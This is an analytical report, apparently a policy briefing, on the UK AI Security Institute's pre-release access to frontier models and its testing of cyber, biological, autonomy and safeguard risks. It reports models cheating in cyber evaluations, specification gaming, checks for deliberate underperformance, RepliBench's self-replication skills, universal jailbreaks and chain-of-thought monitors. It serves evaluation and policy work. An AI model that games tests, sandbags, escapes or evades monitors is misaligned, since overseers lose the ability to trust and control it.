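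Reuters took the change as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but two days before the Telegraph's report his new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Alternatively, the Americans may have finished reviewing the models they were worried about. In that case they would have given up little by reversing their position, and the same dispute could return with the next generation of models. It is unclear whether Washington attached any conditions, such as a right to test first.

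Narayan publicly acknowledged AISI's testing of new models in his statement of 12 October. The Telegraph had described Britain as regaining access it had lost, whereas Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access. The word was tactful towards Washington, and perhaps also fair, if AISI had kept its access to some developers throughout.

However, Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement therefore shows that AISI was testing at least one new American model, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI and Anthropic had started sharing models again.

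### Which models AISI has received

Better evidence on that point comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the model's release and includes AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and monitorability (how easily overseers can tell what it is doing). AISI must have had access to the model some time before its release to complete these tests.

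The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is similar. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. By 21 November, Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), was discussing a section on misaligned behaviour that AISI had found. OpenAI could have added this section after the launch, but four days would be very little time to test a model, agree on the findings and publish them. It is much more likely that AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and so that OpenAI had resumed sharing after the October reversal.

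It is unconfirmed whether AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model's system card included a report on its capabilities by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, so Anthropic was working with outside testers. The gap about AISI is important because Anthropic is the company that is known to have left it out.

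| Model | Date | Did AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and OpenAI o1 | Results published in late 2024 | Yes | Joint evaluations with the US institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Results published in November 2025 | Yes | AI Security Institute tested an early version |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos | Discussed in the Lords in June 2026 | Yes | A minister confirmed it |
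| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Released on 1 September 2026 | No | Press reports; de Zoete acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September 2026 | Yes | System card from OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released on 22 September 2026 | Unconfirmed; Kelly suggests not | Press reports of the White House request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under evaluation on 12 October 2026 | AISI was testing it by that date | Statement by Narayan |
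| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released on 17 November 2026 | Almost certainly | System card, as Mowshowitz described it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Released in November 2026 | Unconfirmed | No public confirmation from AISI or Anthropic |

The table is probably incomplete, because AISI does not have to announce every model it receives. A "yes" could mean that AISI had a model for a month with every safeguard removed, or for a few days in a version close to the public one. Parliament could better judge the arrangement if AISI published the dates and conditions of its access, as SecureBio did.

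### Proposals for a legal right to test

The government could respond by passing a law that requires companies to give access, instead of asking them for it. Labour's 2024 manifesto, written before the dispute, promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding. Testing was still voluntary when the White House made its request almost two years later.

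More recent proposals go beyond access. The peer who raised Fable 5 and Mythos in June wanted AISI to be able to block a launch. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Jones, the bill would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI and require ministers to watch for and limit systems that might lead to it. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

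Parliament could give AISI the right to examine a model without the much larger power to block its release. To be useful, the law would have to require developers to notify AISI some weeks before a launch, provide versions without safeguards and supply enough technical information for a fair test, with a penalty for refusal. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

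The case for a legal right of access is fairly strong in principle. Ministers could criticise a developer without worrying that it would deny AISI access, and AISI could publish awkward findings more freely. The same duty would apply to every developer, so a company that cooperated would not lose time to a rival that didn't. AISI's access to a dangerous model would also no longer depend on a minister's relationship with a few executives.

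But developers could respond by leaving the British market or launching later there. They seem unlikely to leave entirely, because Britain is a large and wealthy market, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Delay is more likely. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had raised questions. British companies would notice a four-month delay much more in 2026 than European ones did in 2023, because companies now use these models to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers do.

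A British law would also have limited reach over American companies. A duty to submit models before their British launch would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, for example, because Anthropic did not offer it in Britain. Parliament could write a broader law covering any frontier model from a company that does business in the country, but it would then be claiming authority over products that nobody in Britain could buy.

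The conflict with American instructions would be even harder to resolve. If British law required Anthropic to give AISI a model while the US government told the company to keep it from foreigners, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them. It would almost certainly obey the US government, which can restrict its exports and could do it more harm than Britain could. Britain could fine the company, but that would not give AISI access to the model.

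Requiring companies to share their models could also make the testing worse. Developers that cooperate willingly can explain how a model works and supply new versions when AISI finds a problem. A company that shares a model only because it has to might send the minimum the law requires, through its lawyers. This may be partly why AISI itself is reluctant to impose requirements. After the July incident in its own cyber tests, AISI would also have to persuade developers that it can handle dangerous models safely.

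On balance, a legal right would help most if a developer stopped cooperating for commercial reasons. It would have done little about Britain's dispute in 2026, in which the main obstacle was the American government. A written agreement with the US would help more in such a dispute. It could treat AISI as a trusted partner under American export rules and guarantee it a fixed period with each model before release, even if CAISI tested the model first. The agreement of April 2024 already provided for the two institutes to share access to models, but it did not stop the White House from making its request. A new agreement would have to bind the parts of the US government that now decide who gets a model.

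## How the institute tests capabilities and safeguards

Once AISI has a model, it must turn a broad worry, for instance that the model could help somebody break into a company, into a test with a countable result. Its examination of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is a good example because there is public information about nearly every stage.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts with a threat, in this case an attacker who tells an AI agent to break into a well-defended company and leaves it to work alone. AISI already had a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence skills, for an easier version of this threat. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, so AISI needed a harder test.

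Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI built the new range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months. The range represents the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model must find a way in that the designers did not intend.

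Next, AISI connects the model to tools. A language model only produces text, so testers use a "scaffold", software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results so the model can continue. AISI gave the models no login details or internet access, and tested them with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled.

According to Constantin, AISI ran the test on an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. These dates confirm that AISI had the model before its launch on 17 November. The model broke into the network in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

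AISI looks at time, cost and method as well as the pass rate. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines gave the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50. AISI found that both Astra models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

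Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can tell whether a test result reflects a model's ability only by reading the transcripts, the records of what the model did. AISI has explained that a pass rate alone can mislead, because a software bug may stop a capable model from solving a task. In one early case study, AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty use of tools. Staff also need to check successes, because AISI has found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

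A test result needs a baseline, which for Zero Energy was the results of earlier models. Some press coverage compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that the model spent its time passing the test and AISI spent its time building it. The comparison does not show how long a human attacker would need.

The last step is to report the results. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "critical" for cyber security. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. It is unclear how much of this was a response to AISI. The public got the results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. AISI describes its role only in general terms, as informing policymakers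 about current and emerging risks, so it is hard to know what ministers learned about the model or when.

### Getting a model to do its best

If a model fails a test because its tools were poor, testers may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Elicitation, which is mostly patient engineering, is meant to prevent this mistake by getting the model to perform as well as it can.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first public overview of its testing and drew on two years of work with more than 30 systems. It describes how AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and agent structure for one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens (chunks of text, often a word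 or part of one, that models read and write) that an unimproved scaffold needed.

*More compute, more capability*, which the AI Security Institute published in summer 2026, showed that raising the number of tokens a model may use changes both how able the model appears and how fast the whole field seems to advance. When the institute gave models larger token budgets on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and newer models gained the most.

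AISI sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over several years, because with no limit, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. On its ranges it has allowed 100 million tokens, and it found that the strongest models would probably still improve with more. AISI also often lacks the access needed to train a model further for a task. Most of its published scores therefore probably underestimate what a determined and well-funded attacker could achieve.

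### How much ten runs can show

Model output is partly random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI therefore repeats its tests. The Trends Report normally used ten attempts per task, and many of the cyber tests of 2026 used five.

Suppose that a model completes a range in 6 of 10 runs. The best estimate of its success rate is 60 per cent, but a model that really succeeds 45 or 75 per cent of the time could easily get the same score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which rates are plausible. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 (the value for 95 per cent confidence), the limits of the interval are:

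(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 10, this becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or roughly 31 to 83 per cent.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The version AISI tested in April had completed it in 3 of 10, for which the interval is 11 to 60 per cent, and this overlaps a great deal with the interval for 6 of 10. If both versions really succeeded 45 per cent of the time, they would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI had somewhat better grounds than these scores for calling the newer version stronger, because that version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

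More runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. A model that succeeds in 60 of 100 runs could still have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 69 per cent. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

When AISI reports an average success rate over many tasks, it calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If the rates on 70 tasks had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error would be about 5 points. A gap of 3 points between two models would then be weak evidence of a real difference.

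These calculations account only for chance. Differences in method can matter as much, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its foreign partners have warned that small changes in how testers work can have a large effect on the results. Comparing AISI's score for one model with another organisation's score for a rival model is therefore risky.

### Cyber tests, from single challenges to whole networks

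The simplest of AISI's current cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a short piece of hidden text, the flag. AISI sorts them into four levels, from tasks for a technically minded person with little knowledge of security to expert tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did slightly better.

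AISI also uses these challenges to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

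The evidence for a rapid rise is good. METR's separate tests of software engineering gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, and the AI Security Institute's own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months whichever single model it left out. The exact rate is much less certain. The institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite had become too easy to measure the best models.

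The ranges test whether a model can combine many such skills, as real attackers must. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A model can get partial credit, which is useful when few runs succeed. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment.

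| Range | Model | Runs that completed it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
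| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals for the published scores. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave an earlier count of 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5, but the difference hardly matters with so few runs.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is far too large to be luck, though AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. But Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended, because a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than planned. They effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. It had automated defences but no security staff watching for an attack, so AISI cannot tell from this test whether the models could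 have avoided detection. Thesis9 reported that AISI plans to test getting in from outside and moving around inside separately in the next version, and to try models from other developers.

I think the result is still alarming. AISI had expected the range to last much longer, but two models solved it the first time it was used. Attackers often do get a first foothold, for instance with a stolen password, and the models needed no human help after that.

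### Chemistry, biology and help for novices

AISI cannot test for dangerous biology as directly as it tests for hacking, because it cannot let a model or a volunteer make a weapon. Instead it uses several kinds of substitute test, each a little closer to practical work than the last.

The first is knowledge, which AISI tests with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. They cover topics such as planning experiments and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 1.6 times as high as the biologists, or roughly 61 per cent.

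AISI also tests whether models can plan experiments as well as recall facts, by asking them to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a procedure. AI graders mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that something essential is missing. To check the marking, AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. In separate tests, models gave better advice than experts on what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

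A model may contain a great deal of information and still be little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. AISI therefore runs "uplift" studies, which compare people who can use an AI model with people who have only the internet. In one study, non-experts had to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. AISI reports that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

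Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean success was 4.7 times as likely. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the ratio would imply a success rate of about 54 per cent in the AI group. This is still a large effect, and it would be substantial even at the bottom of the interval.

The study measured whether people could write a plan, but carrying one out also takes practical skill, equipment and materials. In internal studies, AISI has found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not show that heavier use caused the success, because the most determined participants may have asked more questions.

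These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a minimum for what the best models can do now. AISI's biological work in October 2026 focused more on limiting access to dangerous abilities. It found that developers of open-weight protein models could remove selected abilities by filtering the training data, but later training might restore them. It also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection.

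### Tests of autonomy

AISI tests autonomy separately because a model that can work alone for a long time is riskier in almost every field. It gives models software tasks and notes how long each would take a person. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40 per cent.

RepliBench, a more specialised set of tests, covers the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers without permission, including obtaining computing power and a model's trained parameters, and keeping a copy running. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 per cent. Both models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and badly at the later ones.

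A model that scores highly on RepliBench might still be unable to escape in practice. The tests are simplified and mostly separate, whereas a real attempt would need every stage to work in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI also checks whether models deliberately underperform, which would make all these scores less reliable.

### How hard it is to defeat the safeguards

To test safeguards, AISI leaves them on and has its staff try to get past them. The staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. AISI mainly measures how long an expert needs to find one. It also checks whether the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, because a jailbreak that produces nonsense does little harm.

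By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the time needed varied widely. An expert got past one model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. For another model, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI described the difference as a 40-fold increase in effort. That figure compares only two models, and AISI found that some other recent systems could still be jailbroken with simple, widely available methods.

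Safeguards also vary within a single model. Developers have worked hardest on biological misuse, and AISI often found it much easier to get help with other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI and Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions to attack AI systems, found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI concluded that the developer's effort on defences mattered most.

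AISI applied the same approach to hacking when it tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Using harmful cyber requests supplied by OpenAI, it found a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A right to test the repaired model would be as useful here as a right to test the original.

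Expert hours are a sensible measure, since most criminals have less skill than AISI's staff and would presumably take longer. However, if the first person to find a method publishes it, everyone else can use it in minutes until the developer responds. Automation may weaken the measure further. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems, so the difficulty of an attack may come to depend more on computing power than on an expert's time.

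### How far open-weight models are behind

Developers can improve the safeguards on a closed model, watch how people use it and ban those who abuse it. They lose most of this control when they publish a model's weights, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from their own copies. The safeguards on the best closed models are therefore most useful while no open-weight model has the same capabilities.

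AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 of its single challenges, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives the four-month figure. Over ten runs on the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the single challenges and further behind on the range. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has so few ranges. It also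 made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can afford to try many more targets.

Later that July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. TechInformed reported that the model completed a simulated network attack and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, the model never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

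The gap of 4 to 7 months is based on past models, and AISI warned that it does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model with the cyber skills of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, would appear between January and April 2027.

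## The testing of Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Argon is the only model Narayan named on 12 October, so it is the best case for checking how AISI's testing fits around a real launch. Google built it for long tasks, mostly in software and business. It led outright on 12 of 18 benchmarks in Google's own charts, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). It can write up to 1 million tokens in one answer, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. At Google, Argon agents rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder's code, and the decoder now runs 2.7 times as fast with the same output. A model that can rewrite code on this scale could probably also find many faults in other organisations' software.

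### Two releases, thirteen days apart

Google released Argon in two stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", when Google was offering it only to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan would get access once the company was convinced that the model was robust enough, but Google gave no date. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post.

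| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Google opens Fairwind with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| 30 September | Google starts giving Fairwind members Argon without its cyber safeguards |
| 12 October | Narayan tells Parliament that AISI is "now conducting" evaluations of Argon |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon generally and publishes its safety report |

AISI was therefore testing Argon before the general release, if only by a day. It is much less clear whether it had started before the release to defenders. Narayan told Parliament that the aim was to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models "before they're released", but did not say when work on Argon had begun. Riley wrote on 30 September that only Fairwind members could use the model outside Google. Read literally, that would exclude AISI, but Riley was probably describing customers, not testers.

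AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests, so at least part of its work on Argon probably started late. If the cyber tests of Argon began when most testing resumed, in the week of 1 October, AISI had about 12 days before the general release, compared with the 18 days SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra.

"Now conducting" also suggests that AISI had not finished testing the day before the release. It may have given Google interim findings earlier, but anything it found after Narayan spoke came too late to change what Google released the next day. Google could still tighten the safeguards afterwards.

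The staged release did help with testing the safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks and weapons development, which Google was still strengthening on 30 September. A tester can measure a model's capabilities before its safeguards are ready, but can judge the finished safeguards only once they exist. The 13 days between the releases were probably the best time for AISI to try to break those safeguards.

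Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. If it kept to the 30 days in the June executive order, American officials had access to Argon by mid-September at the latest. There is no sign that Google received the White House's request to hold models back from AISI.

### What Google DeepMind has agreed with AISI

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has worked with AISI on testing since November 2023. In December 2025 the two extended this work to include research. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out the published terms. Demis Hassabis signed it with Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary. It provides for AISI to have "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models, and for an exchange of information on AI capabilities, economic effects and security risks. The memorandum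 is voluntary and not legally binding, and it runs for 36 months, so it should last until about the end of 2028.

Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described the research from Google DeepMind's side. The company would share models, data and ideas with AISI, and the two would publish joint reports. They chose three subjects:

- how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
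- how a model can harm people's wellbeing while it follows their instructions correctly
- how AI might affect the economy, which they would study by simulating real work tasks and having experts score the results

UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and third as initial areas, and says the research builds on existing model testing.

The memorandum covers joint research much better than independent testing, which needs different rules. Research partners choose a question together, pool their data and agree on what to publish, but an independent tester has to choose its own tests, reach its own verdict and be free to report a bad one. The memorandum includes priority access as part of a promise of joint research. It does not specify how long before a release AISI gets a model, whether it gets a version without safeguards, or whether it may publish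 findings that Google dislikes. AISI and Google may have settled these points privately.

The joint research should make AISI better at testing, since people who know how Google's models reason are more likely to notice when something is wrong. But AISI could also end up judging its own work. Google uses separate monitors to watch Argon's chain of thought and actions, and they can stop the model if it goes beyond what the user intended. If the research improves such monitors, AISI will later have to test a protection it helped design.

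In the same memorandum, Google and the government also agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and Google said it would seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. DSIT said the agreement would neither help nor hurt Google in competitions for government contracts. That is a sensible safeguard, but the government is still a possible customer for the models that AISI examines.

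### How critical capability levels work

Google judges its models against thresholds that it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines these as the levels at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

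A beginner who wanted to grow a dangerous virus would need more than textbook knowledge, because they would also have to notice when an experiment had failed and work out why. A threshold for this route would therefore have to include practical troubleshooting, and a model that could only provide textbook knowledge would fall below it.

The phrase about protections matters because, under this framework, Google may release a model that reaches a critical level if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The case for release then depends mostly on how good the safeguards are.

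The levels fall into three groups: misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; and misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates to 17 April 2026, treats the last two together. It also has "tracked" capability levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to understand its circumstances and escape notice.

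Google also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. A substantially stronger successor would therefore have been close to the critical level.

A developer can't easily show that such a model is still below the critical level. Failing a well-run test of a necessary skill is decent evidence that a model lacks the skill, but passing is weaker evidence that it has the skill, because tests are usually easier than the real task, as Zero Energy was. Once a model passes all the tests, the developer can no longer rule out that it has reached the critical level, and the cautious course is to protect it as though it had.

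### Google's safety report

On the day of Argon's general release, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, and a shorter post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google DeepMind also updated Argon's model card, a structured summary of the model and its evaluation. By then, Fairwind members had been able to use the version without cyber safeguards for almost two weeks.

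The report assesses Argon against the critical levels for all three kinds of misuse, but its chapter on safeguards describes tests for only two, cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google was still working on these two dangers when it announced the model. Testing only these safeguards suggests that Google thought Argon had reached the critical levels in both fields, or at least could not rule it out. Google's formal conclusions on them begin on pages 31 and 39.

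For each of the two, Google ran two kinds of safeguard test. Coverage evaluations measure the range of harmful requests that the safeguards catch. Adversarial robustness tests measure how well the safeguards hold when someone deliberately tries to get past them, and Google considers how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether one exists. The difference matters because a filter could catch every plainly worded request for help with a pathogen and still miss the same request when it is disguised.

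Google's assessment of manipulation against the critical level takes up about 11 pages, compared with two for cyber attacks. This is probably because manipulation is harder to test, and the extra length doesn't mean it is more dangerous. A hacking test has a clear result, since the model either gets into the system or doesn't. Testers of manipulation have to decide what separates it from honest persuasion, and then whether a change of mind in an experiment would last or lead to any harm outside it.

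For loss of control, Google assessed the capability levels and then considered the risk more broadly, including the assumptions its conclusions depend on. It also examined Argon for cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model meets the letter of a task but defeats its purpose.

Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Both can be true because the stages that remain slow limit the speed of the whole project. For example, if writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 per cent of its former time, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast overall.

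The first finding is reassuring, but Google holds the relevant records and has the most to gain from the answer. Thousands of its employees already use Argon, according to Riley, and its agents have freed more than 300 tebibytes of wasted memory in Google's data centres. Neither fact shows that AI research has sped up. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how long projects took before and after the model arrived. The memorandum of December 2025 might give AISI a way to ask for this information, because Google DeepMind agreed to exchange "indicators of accelerating AI progress".

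### The outside testers

Google's report has a general section on "independent external safety testing", and its assessments of weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation also have sections on it. The assessments of the loss-of-control levels and of the risk from AI research have no such section. That is a pity if outsiders did little testing in those areas, since those assessments rely most on information that only Google has.

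Google DeepMind has used outside testers before, and for Gemini 3 Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, in addition to the partnership with AISI. Testers chosen by the company can still give honest results, but a failure to break the safeguards in two days is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work than a failure in three weeks.

The public knows that AISI tested Argon, the one model Narayan chose as his example, but not what AISI concluded. Narayan gave Parliament no results from the evaluation of the model's risks and safeguards, and AISI does not appear to have published any since. Its December account of the Zero Energy range covered only OpenAI's models. Google's report could hardly have contained AISI's complete findings, because AISI was still at work the day before the report came out.

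AISI may have good reasons to withhold some of this information, since describing a working jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed the weakness. But it could disclose whether Google acted on the institute's findings without revealing how to carry out an attack.

### Fairwind and the early release to defenders

By 30 September, Fairwind had signed up more than 650 organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Its members and Google's own teams get Argon with the cyber safeguards removed.

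The case for giving defenders the unrestricted model first is strong. A defender looking for a flaw in a program asks a model much the same question as an attacker does, so a safeguard that stops one will often stop the other. With early access, defenders can find flaws and have them repaired before anyone else can use Argon to look for them. As an example, Google said at the launch that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

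Thirteen days is a short head start, though. The hospital software's supplier has to write a fix and check that it breaks nothing, and then each hospital has to install it, often on machines that staff cannot easily switch off. The fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. After the general release, defenders still have one advantage, a version of the model without the public version's safeguards.

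The main risk is that the unrestricted version reaches the wrong people. Google needs to trust each organisation and everyone there who can log in. If each of 650 members independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance in any month of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one intrusion that month would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48 per cent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and security companies may do much better, but small risks add up quickly across a programme of this size.

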